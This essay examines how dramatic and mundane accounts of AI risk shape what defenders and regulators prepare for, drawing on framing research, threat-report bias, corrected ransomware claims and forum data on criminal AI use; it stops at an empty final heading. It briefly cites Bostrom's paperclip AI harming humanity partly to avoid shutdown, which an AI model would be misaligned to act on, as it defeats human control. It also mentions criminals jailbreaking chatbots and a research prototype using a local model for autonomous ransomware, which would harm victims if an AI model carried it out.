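# How dramatic and mundane accounts of AI risk affect what defenders and regulators prepare for

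## What makes an account of AI risk dramatic or mundane

Accounts of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) tend to be either dramatic or mundane. Dramatic accounts describe a spectacular event, such as a machine escaping its operators' control or a cyberattack that nobody can stop. Mundane accounts describe ordinary harms that AI makes faster and cheaper to commit, such as fraud, phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) and fake sexual images of real people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the dramatic kind from the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded in 1863 to machines dominating humanity, through the mathematician Alan Turing to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips wipes out humanity, partly because people might switch it off.

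Many people who work on the present harms of AI believe that attention to catastrophic dangers takes attention or resources away from those harms, a view known in AI policy debates as the distraction hypothesis. In security, *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 essay from the Washington research institute CSIS, similarly warns that defenders who fixate on AI-discovered zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) risk "preparing for the wrong fight".

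Academics who work on AI and its possible futures have voiced a similar worry. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 of them in 2020, in fields ranging from computing to literature. The interviewees described some negative stories as "existentially spectacular", with AI surpassing human intelligence and taking over, and others as "individually threatening", with AI endangering people's livelihoods and safety. They said stories about everyday uses were missing. Chubb and colleagues did not count stories, so the interviews show what specialists believe about the coverage but not whether they are right.

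### One theft, told twice

Framing here means choosing which features of a risk to emphasize without changing the facts. The idea comes from communication research. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable). He says a writer can do this to define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy.

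Entman describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that isolates the effect of wording. Participants imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. A second experiment described the same programmes in terms of deaths, so the certain option was one in which 400 people would die. Only 22 percent chose it.

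Two accounts of the same AI risk usually differ in which facts they leave out, not just in wording. Suppose a payments clerk at a bank gets a call from someone who sounds like the finance director and asks for an urgent transfer of $600,000 to a new supplier. She sends it. Investigators later learn that the caller cloned the director's voice with a cheap AI tool, using a recording of a conference talk. They also learn that the bank had a rule requiring staff to call back on a known number before paying any new account, but managers had let it lapse. Finally, they find that the same gang called 30 other firms that month, two of which also paid.

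| | Dramatic framing | Mundane framing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A machine can now pass for any executive | A gang tries the same trick on dozens of firms, and a few pay |
| Cause | The power of voice-cloning AI | A call-back rule that nobody enforced |
| Moral judgement | Blame the criminals and the firm that released the tool | Blame the managers who let the rule lapse |
| Remedy | Detectors for synthetic voices, limits on cloning tools | Ring back, and hold first payments for a day |

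Everything in both columns is consistent with what the investigators found. Dramatic framing centres on a sudden, vivid, extreme event, often with a villain or a machine that acts by itself. Mundane framing centres on frequent, familiar harms and the ordinary weaknesses that let them happen. Entman stresses that what a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes, and both versions here omit something important. The dramatic version leaves out that one phone call would have stopped the theft, while a reader of the mundane version may not realise that a bank can never again rely on staff recognising a colleague's voice.

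The gang's 31 calls also illustrate industrialised harm, in which a repeatable process produces many small cases that add up to a large total. A writer who wants a striking story will pick the most dramatic case and leave out the total.

### Vividness and severity

How dramatic a risk seems can differ from how serious it is. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) judged that radiation from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would probably kill no one, yet the accident devastated the plant's owner and brought stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power. They contrast it with indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, which drew little public interest despite being well-documented and significant hazards.

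Some accounts of AI risk are harder to classify as dramatic or mundane, because an undramatic path leads to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Kasirzadeh separates two hypotheses about how such a catastrophe could happen. On the decisive hypothesis, abrupt, large-scale events cause it, as in the paperclip story. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor on its own.

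Her illustration, set in 2040, uses harms that belong in a mundane account. Criminals break into household devices and steal identities. Deepfakes spread through the news until people stop trusting it, automation removes nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets that were already unstable crash, distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. In this accumulative story, many separate AI systems each damage a different part of society and the damage compounds, whereas in the decisive story a single superintelligence reaches nearly every system at once and nothing checks it.

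A thought experiment of this kind shows that such a path is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how fast COVID-19 spread disruption. The pandemic is better evidence that a collapse could be fast than that it would be permanent, since the world recovered from the economic shock. Even if the objection is right, the distinction still holds in a weaker form, because small harms could accumulate into a disaster that is not existential.

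The philosopher Vredenburgh uses financial crises as a model for slow dangers. For years banks held less and less cash in reserve, but because they could borrow from one another, the system kept absorbing shocks, and no failure came early enough to prompt stricter rules. Slow dangers may therefore give no warning accident, so she recommends monitoring and something like the stress tests that central banks now run. Kasirzadeh likewise matches the two hypotheses to different institutions. She proposes centralised control, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, for decisive risks, and a network of sector regulators who share data for accumulative ones. If she is right that present harms can compound into catastrophe, some work against fraud and disinformation also helps prevent catastrophe, and the trade-off that the distraction hypothesis assumes becomes less sharp.

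### From a story to a loss

The distraction hypothesis is about preparedness, meaning the staff, tools, rules and rehearsed procedures people can use when harm comes, rather than how worried they are. *Preparedness* (2017), a glossary entry from the United Nations office for disaster risk (UNDRR), covers knowledge and capacities, with examples such as contingency plans, stockpiles and field exercises, and requires legal and budgetary backing for them. A bank's board may worry about voice cloning, but the bank is prepared when its clerks always ring callers back.

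Getting from a dramatic story to a worse-prepared bank takes five steps, and the claim needs all of them.

1. *Reports over-represent the spectacular.* Journalists, and the security firms, AI companies and agencies that publish threat reports (accounts of what attackers are doing), give rare and striking dangers more room than their share of the harm. This fails if coverage roughly tracks harm.
2. *Audiences' fear follows the reports.* Psychologists call the likely mechanism the availability heuristic: people judge an event probable when examples come easily to mind. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how it feeds on itself, as some people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it and others repeat it to protect their reputations. This fails where people judge from their own experience. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does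 not prove that it influenced readers.
3. *Fear of one danger lowers concern for another.* This treats worry as a fixed stock. It fails if alarm about AI spreads from its catastrophic dangers to its everyday ones, which survey experiments can check.
4. *Money and rules follow concern.* This fails if budgets depend on other things, such as legal duties, insurers' demands or last year's budget.
5. *The neglected harm was the one where effort would have prevented more loss.* This fails if the dramatic danger deserved the money after all.

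Any one of these five claims can be false while the others are true. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Even if fear has little effect on a security team's spending, the team may still be spending on the wrong things, for instance because a vendor sold them well.

Researchers described much of this chain before anyone applied it to AI. In Kasperson and colleagues' model, news of a hazard passes through scientists, the media, activists and public agencies, each of whom strengthens or weakens the message before the public and regulators respond. *Social amplification of risk*, a study of 128 hazard events, concluded that this strengthening and weakening substantially affects a hazard's social and economic impacts.

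The best evidence that public concern influences how regulators spend money comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, Hammitt reports that EPA staff ranked the dangers under the agency's authority and found that its resources tracked opinion polls instead of their ranking. The staff thought the public and the agency ranked some dangers too low, including indoor radon and climate change. Public attention can also distort risk analysis. Kasperson and colleagues describe how, in 1984, amid public anxiety about contaminated food and groundwater, the EPA concentrated on those two routes of exposure to the fumigant ethylene dibromide, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source.

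A large body of work on framing and politics counts against this. Amsalem and Zoizner (2022), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments and found that framing had medium-sized effects on citizens' attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on their behaviour. The effects were small in more realistic studies where frames competed. So an account can frighten people without changing what they do. This weakens the claim that fear leads individuals to act, though it leaves open whether officials respond to a frightened public. Even Kuran and Sunstein, who mostly want to shield regulators from public scares, grant that campaigns built on vivid cases often do good by alerting people to problems they had long ignored.

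### Expected loss and the next dollar

The fifth step is the hardest to judge because it requires comparing a rare disaster with a common nuisance. The usual tool is expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by the damage it would do. In Kasirzadeh's medical example, a chatbot has a 1 percent chance of giving wrong advice and the average liability claim costs $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

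Expected loss measures how big a danger is, but the choice of where to spend depends on how much loss each extra dollar would avoid, because extra money may do little to reduce a large danger. Suppose a bank has $1 million to add to its security budget. It faces a 1 percent chance each year of an AI-driven attack that would shut its payment system for weeks and cost $2 billion. It also suffers 4,000 impersonation frauds a year, which cost an average of $2,000 each. The extra million could buy either a backup system that slightly lowers the chance of a shutdown or call-back checks that prevent a quarter of the frauds.

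| | Attack on the payment system | Impersonation fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss now | 1% × $2 billion = $20 million | 4,000 × $2,000 = $8 million |
| After the extra $1 million | 0.95% × $2 billion = $19 million | 3,000 × $2,000 = $6 million |
| Loss avoided | $1 million | $2 million |

The disaster is two and a half times as large a danger, but the money should still go to the call-back checks. If the backup system would cut the chance of the attack to 0.85 percent instead of 0.95 percent, it would avoid $3 million of expected loss, and the money should go to the backup system instead. At 0.90 percent, the two options would be equally good.

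The bank can count its frauds again next quarter, but it can't tell from experience which of those figures is right, because the attack happens about once a century under either. Two sensible people may therefore agree about every fraud statistic and still disagree about the budget, because one of them trusts the backup system more.

The bank can also switch from one danger to the other later. The first million would prevent the frauds that are easiest to stop, so a second million might prevent only 450 more, worth $900,000. On the original figures, the backup system would then be the better buy.

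Hammitt makes the same argument with three hypothetical risks, the smallest of which is the best place to spend a little extra money. He allows that ranking dangers by size is a fair shortcut when the biggest are also the cheapest to reduce, and that ranking by cost-effectiveness requires much more information. Another weakness of ranking by size is that the result depends on how one groups the dangers. Air pollution may rank high as a single item, while some of its components rank low when listed separately. "AI-enabled crime" could likewise move up or down a list depending on whether voice cloning and phishing have their own entries.

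In simulations, Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, found that shortcut formulas such as probability times impact could deliver as little as 60 percent of the risk reduction that the best allocation achieved for the same money. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost delivered 98 to 100 percent, except at the smallest budgets. His simulated risks were independent of one another, which real ones often are not. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, showed that when the benefits of measures are uncertain and correlated, working down any priority list can fail to select the best set. For example, two safeguards that rely on the same outside supplier may both deserve to rank at the top, but the bank would be unwise to buy only those two, because a failure at the supplier could disable both.

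Kasperson and colleagues also object to expected loss because it assumes that society should be indifferent between a frequent small harm and a rare large one whenever probability times loss is the same for both. People also care whether they chose a risk, whether they can influence it and whether it could be catastrophic, and Kasperson and colleagues regard some of these concerns as legitimate. The invented bank, for example, could absorb $8 million of fraud every year indefinitely, but a single loss of $2 billion might close it. A bank that gives extra weight to its own survival could reasonably buy the backup system first, even if it accepted the figures in the table.

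## Which cyber threats get reported, and why

A bank can count the frauds it has suffered, but it relies on what others publish to learn about attacks it hasn't yet faced. Much of that comes from threat reports that security firms post free on their websites. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021), in *A tale of two cybers*, warn that officials and scholars often have no other source of data on digital espionage and sabotage. If firms mostly write about spectacular attacks, readers will get a lopsided picture even when every report is accurate.

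### How a threat report comes to exist

A security firm mostly sees attacks on its clients. Its researchers also search shared collections of suspicious files, such as Google's VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a program to scan it for malware. The firm therefore often sees attacks on large companies and governments, but it relies mainly on luck to find attacks on human rights groups that can't afford protection.

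According to Maschmeyer and colleagues, these firms have three main products: free public reports, fuller reports for paying subscribers, and custom protection at a much higher price. The free reports mainly advertise the other two. Buyers can't easily measure how well a firm protects its customers, so the firm shows its skill by publicly analyzing an impressive attack. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at the security firm Kaspersky, called the aim a "PR-coup" that attracts subscribers and earns the industry's respect.

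Cybersecurity firms publish only some of what they investigate. Maschmeyer and colleagues used public statements, earlier research and an interview with a researcher at a prominent firm to identify three criteria that make firms more likely to report an attack publicly: a new method, such as a zero-day exploit; a prominent victim, preferably in a sector that buys security; and a notorious attacker, which for these mostly North American firms tends to mean Russia, China, Iran or North Korea. An ordinary phishing attack on a small charity by a little-known gang meets none of these criteria.

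Journalists cover only some cyber threat reports, and they shorten the ones they cover. *Eliminating a Blind Spot* (Maschmeyer, 2018) gives the example of Aurora, a 2009 espionage campaign that compromised more than thirty large corporations. The campaign became infamous for the theft of Google's source code, but few people heard about its other main target, the Tibetan community.

### What 700 reports covered

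To test for bias, Maschmeyer and colleagues collected 700 public reports, dating from 2009 to 2018, on targeted digital attacks. Security firms wrote 629 of them, and independent research centres wrote the other 71. These centres included Citizen Lab, a Canadian university group that investigates attacks on dissidents and journalists.

Of the 629 commercial reports, 82 (13 percent) discussed a threat to civil society, meaning activists, charities, journalists and similar groups. Such a threat was the main subject of 22 reports (4 percent), a secondary subject of 30, and mentioned only in passing in another 30. Only eight reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, though Citizen Lab had detected spyware infrastructure in 12 countries in 2012 and in 51 by 2018.

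The firms and the research centres also tended to blame different governments. When firms blamed a government for an attack on civil society, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The research centres traced six campaigns to those three countries and eleven to other governments, including Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia. The firms reported no attacks on civil society in South America and only three in Africa, all in Egypt, while the research centres documented twelve in five African countries and six in Latin America.

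Maschmeyer and colleagues also compared the firms' published reports with calls to a helpline that the digital rights group Access Now runs for people under digital attack. The helpline data run from January 2016 to May 2018, which is 29 months, although the paper gives 17. The calls came from a much wider and more even spread of countries, with many from poorer regions that the firms hardly covered. Only people who know about the helpline can call it, and Maschmeyer and colleagues concede that helpline calls and published reports are very different kinds of data.

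The researchers then compared three Citizen Lab investigations with commercial reports on the same attackers. In one case, Tainted Leaks, hackers stole a journalist's emails and added false information before leaking them. The suspected group was APT28, which US prosecutors have tied to Russian military intelligence. Of the 57 reports firms had written on APT28, 15 (26 percent) mentioned civil society and two made it a priority. In two APT28 phishing campaigns whose targets investigators had broken down by type, civil society was the second-largest group, at 21 percent of targets in one and 36 percent in the other. Compared with those figures, the share of reports mentioning civil society is not obviously too low. The fact that only two reports made it a priority is better evidence of neglect.

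Citizen Lab's report Spying on a Budget describes a phishing campaign against Tibetan activists that cost its operators about $1,000. No security firm mentioned the campaign or its operators before the report or in the six months after it. Recorded Future then reported on the same attacker, who had moved to more sophisticated methods.

Maschmeyer and colleagues considered the remaining case, Familiar Feeling, the hardest test because their theory made no strong prediction about it. The attacker, Tropic Trooper, was moderately skilled and targeted governments and companies as well as Tibetans. Five commercial reports covered the group, and none mentioned civil society. One of them, by Trend Micro, listed a web address containing "tibetnews" among the technical traces without commenting on it. The accounting firm PwC quoted Citizen Lab's work on the group but did not mention the activists.

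The study is good evidence that firms leave out attacks that others can find, but it can't show how large the gap is, because nobody has a full count of attacks to compare with. Research centres have their own bias towards reporting threats to civil society, and Deibert directs Citizen Lab, which supplied all three cases. The data also cannot prove what caused the pattern, as the study acknowledges. Firms would produce a similar pattern if they simply reported whatever they found on their clients' computers, without considering marketing.

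For AI risk, a bigger limit is that the sample includes only targeted attacks, which leaves out mass fraud and other industrialised harm. The claim that threat reports neglect those harms is therefore inferred from the reports' selection criteria, which favour new methods over cheap, familiar ones, rather than from a count.

Zeltser, a security specialist, told Cybersecurity Dive that if society finds the industry's coverage insufficient, it should look to taxpayer-funded bodies to fill the gap, which is a reasonable answer to the charge of neglect. In the same article, Maschmeyer advised defenders to guard against the common methods of known attackers and to make staff aware of common threats.

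### The claim that AI drives 80 percent of ransomware attacks

Reports can distort the picture of cyber threats by overstating them as well as by leaving some out. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) stated that AI drives 80 percent of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Two of its four authors were from the cybersecurity group at MIT's Sloan business school, and two were from Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

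The claim that 80.83 percent of recorded attacks were AI-driven comes from labelling eight criminal groups as users of AI and counting all their attacks, whether or not anyone had found AI in a particular attack. The eight groups' totals, including 815 attacks by LockBit, 548 by RansomHub and 314 by Akira, add up to exactly 2,272 of the 2,811 recorded attacks. Under this method, if one LockBit member had once used a chatbot to polish a ransom note, all 815 of the group's attacks would count as AI-driven.

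The evidence for the labels was thin too. The paper cited one source for each of the eight groups, and only two of the sources' titles mention AI. One is a report by the security firm Check Point on FunkSec, which carried out 74 of the attacks, under 3 percent of the total. The other is a web page warning that Akira was about to begin AI-driven attacks in 2025, which doesn't justify counting its 2024 attacks as AI-driven. The paper also described WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, although both were self-spreading programs from 2017 that followed fixed instructions.

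The paper appeared in April 2025 and spread in September, when MIT Sloan promoted it in a blog post. The post was titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. On 11 September, Çelebi (2025), in *MIT Sloan*, stated the figure as fact in a headline. The same day, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, said that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the figure came from comprehensive real-world data. Neither had to exaggerate much, because the paper had already shifted from describing groups that use AI to describing attacks that AI drives.

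The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the ransomware groups, called the findings "almost complete nonsense", and MIT Sloan withdrew the paper. In TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that criminals are using AI more in ransomware, that "we should find a way to measure it" and that companies can prepare now. These points are much weaker than the original findings, and the second implies that nobody had a good measurement. Techzine reported a possible conflict of interest, because two MIT professors sit on the board of Safe Security, which funds the collaboration.

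The correction was less visible than the claim. Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, the retitled version of the MIT Sloan post, has an editor's note about a working paper "being updated" but doesn't mention the number. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* pointed out that the TechRadar writer who covered the withdrawal had earlier repeated the claim uncritically, and didn't mention this in either article. Pixel Envy also quotes Beaumont on what defenders should have learned instead, which is that people who respond to break-ins keep finding the same causes: stolen passwords and unpatched devices.

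### PromptLock

In late August 2025 the security firm ESET (2025) announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program sent prewritten prompts to gpt-oss-20b, a free OpenAI model that it accessed locally instead of through OpenAI's service, and the model wrote short scripts that searched the victim's files, copied some of them out and encrypted them. ESET had found the samples on VirusTotal, and its researchers wrote from the start that they had seen no attacks and thought the program was a proof of concept or unfinished work.

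ESET's press release of 27 August made it easy to miss that the ransomware was a proof of concept. The title called it "the first AI-powered ransomware", and the caveat appeared lower down, in a sentence that went on to call the threat "very real". The release ended with a description of the company's products. ESET also noted in the release that the prompt included a Bitcoin address, which was odd because the address was reportedly linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's pseudonymous inventor, and a real extortionist would have had no use for it.

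Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and colleagues had built the program to show that a language model could carry out a complete attack by itself, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* traced the confusion to the team uploading the prototype to VirusTotal, where nothing clearly marked it as academic work. On 3 September ESET added a note about the researchers but maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That is defensible if ransomware means code that could hold files to ransom, but nobody had attacked anyone with it. The OECD's monitor made the same distinction in *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), classing the case as a hazard (a harm that could plausibly have happened) and acknowledging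 that no actual harm had occurred.

In May 2026, Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap* still described PromptLock as the first AI-powered ransomware to write its own encryption scripts for several operating systems. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* reported that hackers were already using AI in file encryption and extortion. Concern about criminals using AI for extortion was therefore justified in August 2025, but PromptLock, a proof of concept, was not evidence for it.

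### Verizon's 31 percent

The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly Data Breach Investigations Report that pools data from many organisations. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) presents that breadth as the report's advantage over those from single security vendors. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Its main finding was that exploited software flaws, the starting point for 31 percent of breaches, had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years.

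In its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon brought AI into the story by presenting its main finding as 31 percent of breaches starting with vulnerability exploitation "in an AI world". Verizon gave no figure for how many of those breaches involved AI, but it claimed that attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in hours instead of months.

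In its release, Verizon also noted that "AI-detected vulnerabilities are in the news" at the same time as software flaws had become the top entry point. Reuters opened *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) with the claim that AI-detected vulnerabilities had surpassed stolen credentials. Someone probably merged the two halves of Verizon's sentence. That changed the claim, because a flaw that AI discovered is not the same as a flaw that an attacker used, with or without AI.

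Other outlets made similar errors. Healthcare Innovation's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Exploitation Now Leading Cause of Data Breaches, Verizon Report Finds* has the error in its title. So does ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), which describes the whole 31 percent as AI-assisted. ThaiCERT is Thailand's computer emergency response team, an official body whose job is to advise defenders.

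Verizon's researchers thought the rise owed more to organisations falling behind on patches (software repairs) than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Lower in its story, Reuters quoted the report's judgement that AI mainly helps attackers automate techniques that defenders already know how to detect, along with a warning that this might soon be out of date. A security manager who read only the headline might look for defences against AI, when faster patching would stop more of the attacks in Verizon's data, whether people or AI had found the flaws. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) opens by urging readers to return to the fundamentals of security.

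### Whether AI companies advertise through alarm

Part of Verizon's material on AI came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes the wider analysis behind it, which covered 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's own investigators had found the accounts.

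An AI company can see what attackers ask its models to do, which a security firm can't. But it sees only its own customers, so its records leave out any criminal who runs a free model on a private machine, the setup the NYU prototype used. And because every account in the data belongs to someone who used AI, the data can show how such attackers work but not what share of all attackers they are.

Maschmeyer and colleagues argue that security firms advertise their skill by dissecting frightening attacks. Critics make a similar charge against AI companies, since a company that warns how dangerous its model could be in the wrong hands is also telling customers and investors how capable the model is. The company may also sell the remedy. Reuters reported that Anthropic had given an unreleased model to Verizon and other organisations for defensive work, and quoted Verizon's security chief, Nasrin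 Rezai: "We need to fight AI with AI."

Supporters of disclosure reply that it is useful and has drawbacks for the company. Anthropic used its findings to update the automated filters that detect dangerous users. It also sorted the attacks by MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, so security teams can check their own defences against the same list. The law firm Mishcon de Reya expects the data to strengthen the case for oversight of AI models. It notes that Anthropic's Fable model passes cyber queries to a less capable model, and that the company now keeps Fable queries for 30 days to detect misuse. Paying customers are unlikely to welcome either measure. A cynic could answer that large companies can bear regulation more easily than small rivals, so a large company may lose little by inviting it.

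Readers can't tell from the reports alone why a company published them, because it would publish much of the same material whether it wanted to warn people or sell to them. But the content is some evidence that the reports aren't only advertising. An advertiser would want to stress new and astonishing attacks, while the Anthropic data in Verizon's report mostly show attackers using well-known techniques.

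Whether outsiders can check a report matters more than why a company published it. The makers of PromptLock could correct ESET within days because the samples were on a public site. Beaumont could dispute the 80 percent figure because he follows the same criminal groups. Only Anthropic holds the records of the 832 accounts, so sceptics can do little to check whether its analysts misread them. Letting independent researchers examine a sample, with users' details removed, would do more to address their doubts than assurances about the company's intentions.

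## What attackers have been observed doing with AI

Criminals discuss their work on open forums, so researchers can study how they use AI without relying on a security vendor or an AI company. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) did this in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, using a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels.

Two imagined extremes describe how criminals might use AI. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a science-fiction series, AI agents run most of a criminal business, and one person can buy the equivalent of a whole gang. In "vibercrime", criminals use chatbots as coding assistants, and their business changes little.

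A keyword search found 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI and started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these, and one of them read more than 20,000 others. They chose 600 at random and used a language model to pick the rest, asking it for threads about AI-assisted coding and hacking. The model's selections were longer and more detailed, but Hughes and colleagues judged that they would have been "wholly misleading" on their own, because the random samples showed that other uses were far more common. An analyst who searches for AI hacking and reads only the results will also overestimate how common it is.

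### Spam, bots and romance scams

The forum users who got the most from AI were running get-rich-quick schemes and small frauds. They filled websites with generated text to earn advertising money, ran social media bots and produced e-books on fashionable subjects. One explained how to copy a directory of local doctors and have a model turn the entries into sentences, producing hundreds of pages that a search engine is less likely to filter out as empty. These schemes earn very little per page or per victim, so they only make money at volume, and they often bring in a few hundred dollars a week.

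Romance scammers used AI to hold more conversations at once and to make fake identities more convincing. One user described replying to messages in real time in a cloned voice and sometimes making a deepfake video call to a customer who wanted proof. Others sold fake nude images of real people. In 2023 one seller charged $1 for one picture and $75 for 90.

Even these businesses took a lot of manual work. Users edited the text so that search engines wouldn't penalise it, and slowed their bots down so that platforms wouldn't ban them. Some romance scammers complained that lonely people now talked to chatbots instead.

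AI made much less difference to hacking. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware. Experienced programmers saved time on routine code, while beginners got more out of ready-made scripts. The researchers think this is because cybercrime was already heavily automated. Most criminals buy or copy their tools, and their growth is limited by dull work that code generation doesn't remove, such as collecting the money, handling customers and keeping servers running.

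Dramatic claims also circulated on the forums about "dark AI" chatbots such as WormGPT, which sellers advertised as free of safety limits. The press and security companies gave these products a lot of attention, but forum users mostly asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, or reported that the code didn't work. The apparent makers of one product withdrew it, complaining that media coverage was harming them and that anyone could get the same results by tricking ChatGPT with a well-known prompt.

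Mainstream models also became harder to trick. By late 2024 users were complaining that new methods stopped working after a few days or a week. Hughes and colleagues, who call their paper critical, concluded that the companies' safeguards do slow down small-time criminals. Their main advice to policymakers is "don't panic", and they consider AI-assisted harassment, especially of women, a more urgent problem than AI-assisted hacking.

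Much of this is inferred from a lack of evidence, and the researchers acknowledge that people who find a profitable method have a reason to keep it to themselves. But they argue that a useful new tool normally leads to a trade in copies, tutorials and support, and they found no such trade for AI hacking. That is good evidence about the open, lower end of the market, but we can learn little from it about gangs that work in private. The evidence on payment fraud that uses a cloned executive's voice is similarly limited. Forum users mostly discussed news stories about it, and the researchers suspect that more professional groups carry it out.

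### What the 832 banned accounts asked for

Guru and colleagues counted 13,873 actions from the ATT&CK catalogue in the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. Anthropic banned more accounts during the period studied, but the analysts kept only those with enough detail to classify. Some of the 832 probably belonged to people who would never post on a forum.

Of the 832 attackers, 560 (67 percent) asked for help writing malware, the most common request. Almost as many (65 percent) wanted to disguise files or code to evade security software, and more than half wanted to collect data from a computer or to disable its defences. Only 54 (6.5 percent) used a model for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network). So most of these attackers used AI to prepare for a break-in and did the work inside the victim's network some other way.

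Those proportions support the mundane account of AI risk, but the share of user accounts rated medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues scored each user account from 0 to 100 by adding up how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted.

The score adds its three parts, although risk formulas usually multiply them, so that someone who builds working malware but has no known victim still gets a meaningful score. As a result, the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. An account can score high because its owner asked for alarming things and got some help.

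Guru and colleagues also grant that better detection may explain part of the rise. The ratio of riskier to low-risk accounts rose from about 0.5 in the first half to about 1.3 in the second. If better detection explained the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching riskier users relative to low-risk ones within a year. Closer study of each account could also raise its score by turning up more to count. Some real increase seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

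Attackers' behavior changed only slightly between the two halves, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Requests for help with malware fell by 12 percent and with phishing by 9 percent, while listing the accounts on a system, which attackers normally do after a break-in, rose by 9 percent.

### Verizon's measure of rare techniques

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) includes an analysis of 793 malicious users between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic supplied the data, so the analysis re-examines largely the same people and isn't independent confirmation.

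In Verizon's data, fewer than 1 percent of the 793 had a high or critical risk rating. If Verizon used the same scale as Guru and colleagues, the rise from 33 to 56 percent was almost entirely a move from low risk to medium. But the two publications describe the ratings differently, so the scales may not match.

To find out whether AI was helping attackers do unusual things or do the usual things more efficiently, Verizon's researchers counted how many known malicious programs in ATT&CK already used each technique in the Anthropic data. The median was 55. Under 2.5 percent of the observations involved a rare technique, which they defined as one used by no more than one known program.

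This is good evidence that most users wanted help with familiar methods, but poor evidence about new methods, because everything in the data had to fit an existing category. Verizon's researchers point out that "rare" here doesn't mean novel. Guru and colleagues note that ATT&CK has no category for an AI agent that plans and carries out an attack by itself. Both analyses were therefore least able to count the behaviour that most worries people who take the dramatic view.

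Verizon could also compare what attackers requested with what happened to organisations. Of the requests about getting into a system, 44 percent involved phishing, but phishing was the way in for 16 percent of breaches, the same share as the year before. Verizon's researchers suggest that AI may improve the English of inexperienced scammers without fooling more employees. The number of phishing breaches could still have grown, if other kinds of breach grew as fast. The report also excludes fraud against individuals, where better English might matter more.

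Attackers have got around better email filters by using the telephone. According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), email phishing fell to 6 percent of intrusions in 2025 as attackers turned to live calls, for instance to persuade an IT help desk to let them past a login check. In Verizon's data on simulated attacks, voice and text-message lures had a median success rate 40 percent higher than email. None of this requires AI; a help-desk worker who has never met the employee, for instance, can't be expected to notice that the voice is wrong.

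### The November 2025 espionage campaign

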